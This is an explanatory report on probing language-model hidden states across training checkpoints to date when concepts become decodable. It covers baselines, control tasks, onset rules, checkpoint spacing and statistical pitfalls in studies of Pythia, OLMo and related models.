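# Probing across training checkpoints to track when concepts become decodable

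## Linear probes, training checkpoints and the question of timing

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a word in it is a noun or a verb, from the numbers a language model computes as it processes the text. Most probing studies examine a finished model. Probing across training checkpoints repeats the probing on many copies of the model saved during one training run, from the random initial weights to the last step, and plots the probe's score against training time. The curve shows roughly when the property became decodable from the model's computed numbers, which researchers can't determine from the finished model alone.

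Chiang and colleagues (2020) probed one model at intermediate stages of training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, extended the method to a wide suite of tests on grammar, facts, commonsense and reasoning to find when in training a model acquires each kind of knowledge. They had to train their own model, a copy of RoBERTa (a language model that fills in masked words), and kept about 62 checkpoints over a million training steps. Published checkpoints have since made it unnecessary to train one. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, ran all his experiments on one laptop, and the main ones took about six hours of computing.

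### Hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it:

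$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \text{update}_\ell$$

The vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus every update so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. The one-billion-parameter Pythia model has 16 layers, so a ten-token sentence yields 160 hidden states, each a vector of 2,048 numbers.

A token's starting vector depends only on the token's identity. The word "love" starts with the same vector in "they love it" and "their love of it", and the two hidden states differ only after attention has mixed in information from the neighbouring words. This matters for probing because a classifier can often do fairly well using the word's identity alone.

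### The probe

Write $h$ for a hidden state and $y$ for the label to predict. The probe is

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ is a matrix with one row per label and $b$ is a vector with one number per label. The expression $Wh + b$ gives each label a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. With two labels this amounts to a single flat boundary through the space of hidden states, with one label on either side. For a numerical property, such as how common a word is, researchers fit a linear regression instead and report the share of variance it explains.

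Fitting the probe changes only $W$ and $b$, while the model's weights stay frozen. For a set of 45 part-of-speech tags and the billion-parameter Pythia model, $W$ and $b$ together hold 92,205 numbers, far fewer than the model has, but enough to memorise many examples. Experimenters therefore score the probe on held-out examples, which were not used in the fit. A concept counts as decodable if the probe predicts it better than a stated baseline on these examples.

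Studies differ in what they give the probe as input. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, fit a separate probe to each layer's hidden state at a single position. Reblitz-Richardson also fits a probe to each layer but first averages the hidden states over the sentence, and Liu and colleagues give the classifier a learned weighted mix of all layers. All three refit the probe at every checkpoint. A frozen probe, by contrast, is fitted once and applied unchanged to the other checkpoints. Training can move the direction along which a model encodes a concept, so a frozen probe may fail on later checkpoints even if a refitted probe could still decode the concept.

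### Checkpoints and the open model families

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Developers routinely save checkpoints, partly so they can recover from a fault during the run (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023, *LLM360*). Few developers publish them. Three open model families provide most of what researchers need to probe across training.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a suite of models built for research of this kind. Each of its eight model sizes comes in two versions, one trained on an ordinary text corpus and the other on the same corpus with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, every size received the same data in the same order. The OLMo family comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) released checkpoints, training data and code with *OLMo*. Ai2 later generated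 a dense set of early checkpoints for its one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, for anyone studying early training (*Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints*). Amber is the first model of the LLM360 project, whose team divided 1.26 trillion tokens of text into 360 equal chunks.

| Model | Saved checkpoints | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | 154 per model | Steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) to step 143,000 |
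| OLMo, 1 and 7 billion parameters | Hundreds | Every 1,000 steps (about 4 billion tokens) |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters, early-training set | 37 | Every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000 |
| Amber, 7 billion parameters | 360 | Every 3.5 billion tokens |

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents the newest of these releases, which includes checkpoints from every training stage. The first stage alone takes more than 1.4 million steps for the 7-billion-parameter model.

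Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely we can date when a concept becomes decodable. Only Pythia has checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000, so a concept that becomes decodable at step 200 can be dated in Pythia, but in OLMo it is already decodable at the first checkpoint after the start. Steps are also a poor unit for comparing families, since each step covers about twice as much text in OLMo as in Pythia. Pythia's models also exist in nine additional training runs with different random seeds, and *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used these to check whether a result was specific to one run.

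Researchers rarely probe every available checkpoint. The same team used all 154 only for a model with 14 million parameters, and used 20 for the larger ones. Wang and colleagues used 19, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so most of them fall early in training.

### Three baselines

A probe's accuracy means little without knowing how well it would score on an untrained model, or when there is no concept to find. In a hypothetical example, a probe predicts whether words such as "love" and "walk" are used as nouns or verbs. The test set has equal numbers of each, so guessing gives 50 per cent. At some checkpoint the probe scores 92 per cent.

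The untrained baseline is the score of the same probe on the same architecture with random weights. It can be well above guessing, because random layers still pass along the identity of the word and some information about its neighbours, and a classifier can use both. Suppose the probe scores 92 per cent on the trained model and 78 per cent on the untrained one, where guessing would score 50. Training the model has then added 14 points to the probe's score, although a comparison with guessing would suggest 42. If a run has a checkpoint at step 0, this baseline is the first point of the curve.

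The lexical floor is the score of a classifier that receives only the words of the text and nothing from the model. In the example, this classifier would learn that "walk" is mostly a verb, and might reach 83 per cent from such regularities. Words alone would then not account for nine of the probe's 92 points. The lexical floor does not change during training, so it appears on the plot as a horizontal line. The probe's curve starts below this line, even though the probe already beats guessing by 28 points at step 0.

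*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task. The experimenter tosses a coin once for each word in the vocabulary and gives every occurrence of that word the resulting label, so "love" might be labelled a verb everywhere, whatever the sentence. A new probe fitted to these labels can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If it scores 70 per cent, the original probe's selectivity is 92 − 70 = 22 points.

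Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers, for part-of-speech tags. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the control labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The extra layer improved accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise, which is a good part of the case for keeping probes linear.

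They also compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in its recurrent layers. The linear probe scored 96.3 per cent on this version and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer, which suggested that training the recurrent layers had achieved almost nothing. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the random version and 31.4 for the trained layer. Word identity was harder to recover from the trained layer, so the probe's nearly equal accuracy there had to come from other information.

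Word identity can become easier or harder to recover over training, just as it does between layers, so a control fitted at one checkpoint will not work for the others. Wang and colleagues fit a control at every checkpoint and layer, and measure decodability by selectivity rather than raw accuracy. With 12 concepts and three random seeds, this comes to nearly 22,000 probes for the billion-parameter Pythia model.

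Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks are rather trivial and do not resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but only one of them in the control task, so the best possible solution is a pure lookup table. This objection seems right, and it means that selectivity discounts memorisation of single words but not, for example, a cue from a pair of neighbouring words. A cruder check is to shuffle the labels across all examples, as Wilam (2026) does in *Calibrated concept profiles*. His probes then score 0.50, which is chance. This guards against leaks between the fitting and test examples, but it does not measure memorisation, because shuffled labels contain no pattern that a probe could memorise and apply to new examples.

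The lexical floor varies greatly with the test sentences. Reblitz-Richardson probed for moral content with pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", and a classifier using only weighted word counts reached 0.86 accuracy on them. It reached 0.59 on his pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, many of which contain the same words in a different order. Equal probe accuracy on the two sets would therefore reflect very different amounts of information beyond word counts.

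### Four questions about one concept

"A probe can predict this" and "the model has learned this" are different claims, with several others between them, and they are easy to confuse. An example that helps to distinguish them comes from BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical contrasts, which pairs the correct sentence "These casseroles disgust Kayla" with the incorrect "These casseroles disgusts Kayla".

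- Decodability: can a probe predict, from the hidden state at "casseroles", that the subject is plural?
- Onset: at which checkpoint does the concept first count as decodable, under a stated rule?
- Use: does the plural information in that hidden state affect which verb form the model predicts? A probe cannot settle this. One has to intervene, by removing the direction that the probe found or by adding to it (steering), and measure the effect on the output.
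- Behaviour: does the model give "disgust" a higher probability than "disgusts"? This needs no probe, only the model's ordinary predictions at each checkpoint, and it yields a curve of its own.

The answers can differ. A hidden state may contain the subject's number even though later layers don't use it, and a model may choose the right verb because that noun and verb often appeared together in its training data. Elazar and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues take up, tested use directly by finding a decodable direction, deleting it, and measuring how much the model's predictions worsened.

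Onset is strictly the first checkpoint at which a particular classifier succeeds on particular sentences. Reading a probe's curve as a history of learning requires assuming that changes in the probe's score follow changes in what the model has acquired. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody has independently validated this assumption.

### Whether the date says more than the final score

Final probe scores are often too similar to compare. Wilam probed OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained mainly on program code, for 164 elements of the Python language. Median accuracy was 0.653 with random weights and 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint, which leaves almost no room for later differences. If nearly every concept is decodable by the end of training, the point at which a concept becomes decodable may be more informative than its final score.

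Two concepts can reach the same final accuracy at different times, so timing could reveal a difference that the final score misses. But the date comes from the same probe and test sentences as the score, and it may share their faults. In the billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Reblitz-Richardson dated four probes and found that their order of onset matched the order of their lexical floors, with earlier dates for sentences that were easier to sort by their words. An early onset might therefore reflect the test set's vocabulary more than the concept. His four dates also come from one training run of one model. Such narrow evidence is fairly typical on this question, where much of the work consists of unreviewed preprints from 2026, often by one or two authors working with one or two model families.

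## How a curve of probe scores becomes a date

To date a concept's onset in a training run, researchers choose checkpoints, extract hidden states, fit a probe at each layer, combine the results across layers, and apply a rule to pick the date. Each step involves choices, and some of them can reverse the order of two concepts' onsets even when the model is the same.

### From checkpoints to scores

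Reblitz-Richardson probed OLMo 2 every 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues probed Pythia at step numbers that roughly double each time, up to 128,000, and then at 143,000. Doubling dates changes precisely early in training, when scores change fast, but less precisely later. For example, they probed no checkpoints between steps 64,000 and 128,000.

The experimenter then runs the labelled sentences through every checkpoint, stores the hidden states and fits a probe to each layer's states. With 16 layers and 37 checkpoints, Reblitz-Richardson needs 592 probes for a single dataset. The sentences, the split between fitting and test examples, and the probe settings have to stay the same throughout, since changing any of them could change the score.

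Randomly splitting the examples into fitting and test sets often isn't good enough. If "The keys to the cabinet" is in the fitting set and "The keys to the door" is in the test set, a probe for plural subjects can succeed by recognising "keys". *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this in nearly all its probes by keeping prompts that share a noun, pair of names or pair of numbers in the same set.

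A poor fit can also make a decodable concept look missing. Wang and colleagues trained one probe to predict the logarithm of a token's frequency, which averages about −6.9 in their data. At their learning rate, the probe's constant term $b$ could move by only about 1.5 over the whole fit, so it never got near that average. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the probe's $R^2$, the share of variance it explains on held-out examples, was −2.99, far worse than always guessing the mean. Yet its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.91. When they subtracted the average from the targets before fitting, $R^2$ rose to 0.83.

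### Combining the layers

Each concept has one curve per layer. To get a single date, Reblitz-Richardson averages the accuracy over all 16 layers at each checkpoint and dates the averaged curve. An average of 0.70 can come from 16 layers at 0.70, or from eight layers at 0.90 and eight at chance. A concept that only a few layers encode may therefore get a late date, or none, even if probes on those layers decode it almost perfectly.

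Wang and colleagues date each layer separately and then average the dates:

$$t^D = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_\ell w_\ell \log t^D_\ell}{\sum_\ell w_\ell}\right)$$

Here $t^D_\ell$ is the date for layer $\ell$ and $w_\ell$ is its weight. The formula is a weighted geometric mean, which is reasonable for dates that range from step 1 to step 143,000. The weights are odder, because each one is the layer's highest value of Concept Energy, the team's measure of how far the gradients of the model's loss concentrate along the probe's directions. The date of decodability therefore depends partly on a quantity other than decodability, and layers without a clear Concept Energy peak drop out.

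An averaged date can also fall at a time when hardly any layer is changing. For token frequency in the billion-parameter Pythia model, the probe improved fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five of the 14 layers that counted, and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight others. The combined date lies between the two groups. An equal-weight average of one layer from each group, for example, gives about step 180, when the probe is not improving fastest in either layer. Wang and colleagues make this visible by plotting the spread of the layer dates next to the average.

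Other studies use a single layer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) probes whether a model keeps track of which task in a list belongs to which name, and its main Pythia curves use one fixed middle layer. This keeps the curve simple, but if the information moves to another layer during training, the concept will seem to fade. Choosing the best layer again at each checkpoint avoids this problem, but the curve then joins points from different layers, and a rise may partly come from a switch between layers.

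### Three published onset rules

Reblitz-Richardson's rule is a fixed threshold. The onset is the first checkpoint at which mean accuracy over the 16 layers reaches 0.70:

$$t_{\text{onset}} = \min\left\{t_i : \tfrac{1}{16}\sum_{\ell=1}^{16} A_\ell(t_i) \ge 0.70\right\}$$

where $A_\ell(t_i)$ is the test accuracy at layer $\ell$ and checkpoint $t_i$. The rule is easy to state and to repeat, but the number 0.70 is arbitrary, and it treats concepts unequally. His probe for morally loaded words already averaged 0.586 at step 0, so it had only 0.114 to gain. His probe for grammatical sentences levelled off at about 0.77, so a threshold of 0.80 would probably have left it without a date. Even one probe can sit awkwardly close to a cut-off: for moral words at step 1,000 his paper gives a mean of 0.760 in one analysis and 0.731 in another. Both clear 0.70, but only one would clear 0.75.

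He and colleagues tie the threshold to the untrained baseline and require the score to stay up. They count a concept as decodable from checkpoint $t_i$ if

$$\text{acc}(t_j) \ge \max(0.55,\ \text{acc}_0 + 0.05) \quad \text{for } j = i,\ i+1,\ i+2$$

where $\text{acc}_0$ is the accuracy at step 0. They applied the rule to the rows of the unembedding matrix, not to hidden states. This matrix is the model's last set of weights, with one row per token in the vocabulary, and it turns the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Their probes predicted from a token's row whether the word belongs to a category such as nouns for animals. Few words belong to any one category, so they used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of members and the share of non-members that the probe gets right. It is 0.50 for guessing, however rare the category. Nothing in the rule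 is specific to unembedding rows, and it would work equally well on hidden states.

Requiring three successive checkpoints above the bar reduces the risk of a false date. Suppose there is nothing to decode, and random error lifts the score over the bar 5 per cent of the time. With 32 checkpoints and independent errors, a rule that accepts the first crossing would produce a false date with a probability of 81 per cent. Requiring three crossings in a row lowers that probability to below half a per cent. In practice the errors are correlated, because every checkpoint is tested on the same examples, so the actual protection is weaker.

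Wang and colleagues use no threshold. They look for the interval between neighbouring checkpoints in which the score $M$ rises most per unit of log training step, and take the geometric midpoint of that interval as the date:

$$s_i = \frac{M_{i+1} - M_i}{\log(t_{i+1}/t_i)}, \qquad t_{\text{steepest}} = \sqrt{t_k\, t_{k+1}}$$

Here $M_i$ is the score at checkpoint $t_i$, $s_i$ is the slope over the interval that starts there, and $k$ is the index of the interval with the largest slope. If two intervals tie, the earlier one counts. A curve that never rises has no date. The date marks the fastest improvement, not the onset, since the concept may already have been decodable for a while.

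Adding a constant to the whole curve doesn't change its slope, so the rule works at any level of the score. In two of Wang and colleagues' grammatical tasks, predicting how far a word is from the word it depends on and how deep it sits in the sentence's structure, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint because the probe did better at memorising random labels for words than at predicting the real ones. No positive threshold on selectivity could have dated these tasks, but both curves rose, so the slope rule gave each a date. Wang and colleagues advise caution about such dates, which seems right.

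The slope rule is sensitive to noise at the end of the run. The last interval, from 128,000 to 143,000 steps, is less than a sixth of a doubling on the log scale. A rise of one point there counts as much as a rise of six points over a full doubling, so a small random fluctuation could in principle give a flat curve a very late date.

### A worked example

The following scores are invented. Chance is 0.50 for both concepts.

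| Step | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Concept B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.70, concept A has its onset at step 2,000 and concept B at step 4,000.

Another common-sense rule dates a concept to the point where its score has completed half of its total rise from chance. Concept A rises by 0.46, so its halfway mark is 0.73, which it passes at step 4,000. Concept B rises by only 0.25, so its halfway mark is 0.625, and it is already above that at step 1,000.

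Every interval is one doubling of the step count, so the slope rule reduces to comparing the gains in score. Concept A gains 0.12, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.04, and concept B gains 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01. Both gain most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so both are dated to step $\sqrt{1000 \times 2000} \approx 1{,}414$.

| Rule | Concept A | Concept B | Earlier concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score of at least 0.70 | 2k | 4k | A |
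| Half of own rise from chance | 4k | 1k | B |
| Steepest rise in log time | 1.4k | 1.4k | Neither |

Each answer is correct for its rule, and all three use the same ten numbers. The threshold measures how soon a probe reaches a given accuracy, which favours concepts with a high ceiling. The half-rise rule removes the effect of the ceiling, but it makes an early date depend on the end of the run. If training continued and the probe's accuracy on concept B rose to 0.90, its halfway mark would become 0.70 and its date would move from step 1,000 to step 4,000, even though the early checkpoints had not changed.

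The date also depends on the baseline. Suppose the untrained model scores 0.50 on concept A and 0.62 on concept B, perhaps because B's test sentences are easier to sort by their words. If we measure from these scores instead of from chance, B's halfway mark is 0.685 and its date is step 4,000, the same as A's. The rule used by He and colleagues would set the threshold at 0.55 for A and 0.67 for B, and would date them at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

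An order is therefore only as reliable as the rule used to date the concepts, and a claim that one concept precedes another is much stronger if it holds under several rules. Such a claim will often fail this test when the two concepts' curves have very different ceilings, as they do here.

### Sparse checkpoints and left-censoring

An onset at one checkpoint means that the score crossed the bar after the previous checkpoint. Concept A's onset is at step 2,000, so its score crossed the bar after step 1,000 and by step 2,000. Wang and colleagues allow for this by treating two dates as simultaneous if they differ by less than half a checkpoint interval, that is, by a factor of less than $\sqrt{2}$. This precaution is useful because averaging over layers produces dates that look more exact than they are. Their date for subject–verb agreement in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model is step 297,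 but the nearest checkpoints they probed are at steps 256 and 512.

Onset dates are most uncertain at the start of training. Statisticians call an event left-censored if it happened before observation began, so only its latest possible date is known. Reblitz-Richardson dates the onset for moral words to step 1,000, the first checkpoint after step 0, and the onset for sentiment to step 2,000. The true gap between them could be anywhere from 1 to 1,999 steps.

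In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) probed six sizes of Pythia at eight checkpoints, the first at step 1,000. Xun scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUROC was already at least 0.990 at step 1,000 for every model size and task, so the curves show only that the onset came no later than that step. The checkpoints don't include the untrained model at step 0, so the curves also don't show how much of the score required training.

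In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, all 35 of He and colleagues' word categories became decodable from the unembedding rows by step 1,000, so a study whose first checkpoint was step 1,000 could not have put their onsets in order. Those onsets would be left-censored, and are best written as "step 1,000 or earlier". If a concept has not reached the threshold by the last checkpoint, its onset has only a lower limit.

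### Choosing the layer on test data

If an experimenter probes 16 layers and reports the highest test accuracy, that number will be too high. For example, if all 16 probes are at chance accuracy (0.50) on 80 test sentences, each score has a standard error of about 0.056, and the best score would average about 0.60 if the errors were independent. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but it can still make a concept appear to cross a threshold too early.

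The remedy is to pick the layer on a third set of examples, the validation set, used only for that purpose. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this in one of their analyses. They also discarded their older Pythia analysis because it had chosen the best layer by test accuracy. For their OLMo 2 results, they had the summary scores but not the code that produced them. Nobody can check how that code chose the layer, so they treat those curves as descriptive only.

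### Small test sets and repeated runs

For a true accuracy of 0.70, the standard error is about 0.11 with 16 test examples, 0.05 with 80 and 0.006 with 6,000. Averaging over layers reduces this error less than averaging independent measurements would, because every layer is tested on the same sentences.

Reblitz-Richardson fitted separate probes for six kinds of moral content, such as care and authority, and tested each on 16 examples. At step 1,000 the authority probe scored 100 per cent and the care probe 87.5 per cent. Because this is a difference of only two examples, he drew no conclusion about which became decodable first.

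He also repeated one of his main probes with four random divisions of the data. This probe separates sentences whose moral character depends on a combination of words, such as lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him. It uses 200 pairs, 40 of them for testing. The onset was step 4,000 in two of the divisions and step 7,000 in the other two. The average of the four curves crosses 0.70 at step 5,000, which is not the onset in any of them. He dated his grammar probe at step 6,000 from a single division. The moral probe therefore comes before the grammar probe in two divisions and after it in the other two, so even with the same model and the same pairs, the order depends on which pairs end up in the test set.

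Studies repeat different parts of the procedure, and so measure different kinds of variation. Wang and colleagues fit each probe with three random seeds, which shows how much the score depends on chance in the fitting. Dividing the data again, as in Reblitz-Richardson's test, shows how much the score depends on the choice of examples. Neither kind of repetition shows whether a concept would become decodable at the same step if the developers trained the model again. That requires probing another training run with different initial weights or a different order of data. Pythia's additional runs make this possible, but few studies of timing use them.

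A small error bar can therefore be misleading. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that one of their intervals, which comes from resampling the test examples, does not cover different training seeds or prompt wordings. Similarly, if two concepts have clearly separate onsets across a hundred splits of the data, this establishes their order only in one model from a single training run.

### Refitted and frozen probes

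All of the dates so far come from refitted probes, which measure whether any flat boundary separates the examples at a given checkpoint. A frozen probe measures whether a boundary learned at another checkpoint still separates them.

Suppose that at step 2,000 the first number in the hidden state is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, and that by step 8,000 the second number follows this pattern instead. A probe refitted at step 8,000 would score 100 per cent, but one fitted at step 2,000 and left unchanged would drop to chance.

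A frozen probe can also fail because training shifts all hidden states the same way. Every example may then end up on one side of the old boundary, so accuracy falls to chance even though the probe's direction still separates the two groups perfectly. The AUROC would stay high because it depends only on the ranking of the examples. Comparing accuracy with the AUROC is therefore an easy way to tell whether the direction has changed or only the cut-off.

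If a probe is fitted at one checkpoint and then frozen, the meaning of the date depends on which checkpoint was used. A probe fitted at the end of training and applied to earlier checkpoints shows when the model's encoding of the concept reached its final form. This date will usually be later than the onset found by refitting the probe at each checkpoint. A probe fitted early and applied to later checkpoints shows how long the early encoding lasts, which matters to anyone who wants to use a probe to monitor a model during training.

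Refitted probes have a different weakness, because each one can use whatever cue works best at its checkpoint. The probe at step 1,000 may rely on the identity of single words and the probe at step 10,000 on sentence structure, so the scores joined in one curve may measure different things. A control task at every checkpoint reveals part of this problem. Fitting both kinds of probe is better still, as Ravulapalli and Chadha did for checkpoints from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where the two kinds gave different curves.

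Xun describes the probes in *Lagged Coupling* as frozen, but trained a separate one for every combination of model, checkpoint and task. Each probe stays fixed only during the experiments at its checkpoint, so by this report's definition it is a refitted probe.

### The faulty Pythia-2.8B checkpoints

Dating a concept also depends on each checkpoint file containing the weights from the training step in its label. Two studies from 2026 found that some files for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model did not. Ravulapalli and Chadha left the model out of their comparison because of duplicate weights. Xun found a corrupted series of checkpoints in a public copy of the model and reports that others later confirmed the fault independently.

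An ordinary probing experiment would not reveal such a fault, because the files load normally and the probes return plausible scores. In the worked example, suppose the file labelled step 2,000 actually held the weights from step 1,000. Concept A would then score 0.60, 0.60 and 0.83 at the first three checkpoints. Its threshold onset would move from step 2,000 to step 4,000, the same step as concept B's, and its steepest rise would move from about step 1,400 to about step 2,800. The plot would show a short plateau and then a sudden jump, which a researcher might report as an abrupt change in the model.

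Hashing the checkpoint files catches duplicates with little effort. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Identical files always give the same string, and different files almost never do. Xun hashed every checkpoint of every model and required all the hashes to differ. Xun also fixed the exact revision of each download so that a later upload could not replace it unnoticed. Xun excluded files that failed the check and kept the 2.8-billion-parameter model in the comparison using files that passed.

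Checkpoints with distinct hashes can still be mislabeled, for example if two labels were swapped. Two files with the same weights but different accompanying data also have distinct hashes, unless one hashes only the weights. Duplicates are the fault that two groups have actually found, and they affect statistics as well as dates. A test for a rising trend counts each checkpoint as a separate observation, so duplicates make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore count only checkpoints with distinct weights, which leaves 7 to 14 for each Pythia model they kept.

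## Why probe accuracy at the end of training hardly separates concepts

In several recent studies, probes on the finished model score close to perfect on nearly every concept, so final accuracy hardly separates them. This is the main reason researchers date each concept's onset instead, even though doing so takes many checkpoints and the date can change with the rule used to define onset.

### Probing for 164 elements of Python

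Wilam's study of OpenCoder-1.5B is the most extreme case. For each element of Python, such as the `for` loop, he generated two sets of short programs. The word "for" begins a loop in one set and appears elsewhere in the other, such as in a string, a comment, a name or another grammatical role. In both sets, the surrounding names and statements follow the frequencies in a public collection of about 253,000 Python files. The probe predicts which set a program came from using the hidden state at the element's first token. That token is nearly always the same in both sets, so its identity alone doesn't help.

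Each set contains 720 programs built from eight basic patterns, with different names and surroundings each time. Wilam put all programs with the same pattern in either the fitting data or the test data.

He fitted probes to the untrained model and to checkpoints at 4.19 billion, 83.9 billion and 2,034 billion tokens. Median accuracy rose from 0.653 in the untrained model to 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint, and was 0.999 at both later ones. No element reached 0.99 in the untrained model. At each trained checkpoint, between 145 and 148 of the 164 elements did, and the lowest score was 0.902.

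Such scores can't rank most of the elements. The difference between 0.998 and 0.999 is one program in a thousand. With 1,440 test programs, a score of 0.998 has a standard error of about 0.0012, and the true uncertainty is larger because programs with the same pattern are not independent. AUROC doesn't separate the elements any better, because its median is 1.000 at every trained checkpoint.

Wilam also tried a harder contrast, between "for" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension such as `[x for x in items]`. Probes on the untrained model scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on contrasts of this kind, but the median score was 0.999 from the first trained checkpoint onwards.

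Onset dates would not separate the elements either, at least with these checkpoints. All 164 elements scored above 0.90 by 4.19 billion tokens, so a threshold of 0.90 gives them the same left-censored date. Wilam addresses this by replacing the probe with a measure of how individual neurons respond.

The task is also fairly easy for a model trained on code. OpenCoder reads from left to right, so the hidden state at "for" depends only on the text up to that point. An earlier opening quotation mark or comment sign is often enough to tell how "for" is being used, and a code model has to keep track of both to predict the next token. The result comes from one model and one programming language, and may be due as much to Python as to probing.

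Near-perfect scores also occur with ordinary text. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), probes for concepts such as scientific topic and positive sentiment were nearly perfect on both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, even though Gemma-2-2B is roughly 30 times larger. Reblitz-Richardson had the same problem with probes for moral content.

### More dimensions than examples

Part of the explanation is geometric. If three points in a plane don't lie on one line, there are eight ways to give each of them one of two labels, and a straight line can separate the labels in all eight. With four points at the corners of a square, a line can separate the labels in 14 of the 16 cases. The two exceptions are those in which opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

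Cover's theorem gives the count for any number of dimensions. Suppose $N$ points lie in general position in $d$ dimensions, which in a plane means that no three are on one line. The number of labellings that a flat boundary can produce is

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

*Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives the version for boundaries that pass through the origin, where the sum stops at $d-1$. A probe's constant term $b$ lets the boundary move away from the origin. This is equivalent to adding one dimension, so the sum gains one more term.

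If $N$ is at most $d+1$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^{N-1}$. The count is then $2^N$, so a linear probe can produce every possible labelling of up to $d+1$ points. With more points, the fraction of labellings it can produce falls gradually. It is still half at $2(d+1)$ points, in line with the threshold of twice the dimension in the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019).

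The billion-parameter Pythia model has hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so a probe could fit any labelling of 2,049 sentences perfectly, provided their hidden states are in general position. Many probing datasets are smaller, such as the 320 sentences to which Reblitz-Richardson fitted one of his main moral probes. A perfect score on the sentences used to fit the probe is therefore no evidence that the model encodes the concept, and only accuracy on held-out sentences is informative.

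In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) probed ResNet50, an image classifier, for 148 concepts such as "dog" and "building". They fitted each probe to 50 images that contained the concept and 50 that didn't. Every probe separated those 100 images perfectly, but average accuracy on new images was 81 per cent.

A probe can score well on held-out images by detecting features that merely tend to accompany a concept, as the same team showed with a second set of probes. For the concept "horse", they collected images without a horse that the first probe had mistaken for horses, and trained a new probe to classify them as horses. Averaged over all concepts, these new probes scored 74 per cent on the real task, although none of their training images contained the concept. Accompanying features could therefore account for up to 24 of the original probes' 31 percentage points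 above guessing.

A probe can exploit almost any cue that the hidden states contain, because with thousands of dimensions there is usually some direction that picks it out. This geometry alone can't explain Wilam's scores, because he tested on held-out patterns and his probes fell to 0.50 when he shuffled the labels.

### Word cues in an untrained network

Words are the most common such cue, and a little algebra shows why a probe can use them even when all the weights are random. Suppose a researcher averages the starting vectors of a sentence with $n$ tokens. Let $c$ be the list of how often each token occurs, and let $E$ be the matrix with one column for each token's starting vector. For a probe with weights $w$,

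$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}Ec, \qquad w^\top \bar h = \frac{1}{n}(E^\top w)^\top c$$

The probe's score is thus a weighted sum of token counts divided by the sentence length. If the dataset contains at most $d$ different tokens, their random vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so the probe can assign any weight to each token. It can then match any linear classifier on token frequencies, even though the network has learned nothing. Much of the information about token frequencies remains in the residual stream at later layers.

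*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) closely matches this algebra, though it used a trained model. The task was to assign a description to one of ten emotions. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 54.6 per cent, and a probe on the model's starting vectors scored 54.5. The best probe on a later layer scored 63.6. With shuffled labels the probe scored 10.6, about the same as guessing, so this control does not show how much the words contribute.

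*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. The paper recommends comparing probe accuracy with an untrained baseline instead of chance, and lists partly trained checkpoints as another useful comparison.

A probe on a trained model can also score highly by relying on little more than word identity. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports probes that identified a word's dictionary form with accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in early layers, while selectivity stayed close to zero, meaning the probes did about as well on arbitrary labels.

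Because the lexical floor varies so much between test sets, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each score as a share of the available room:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

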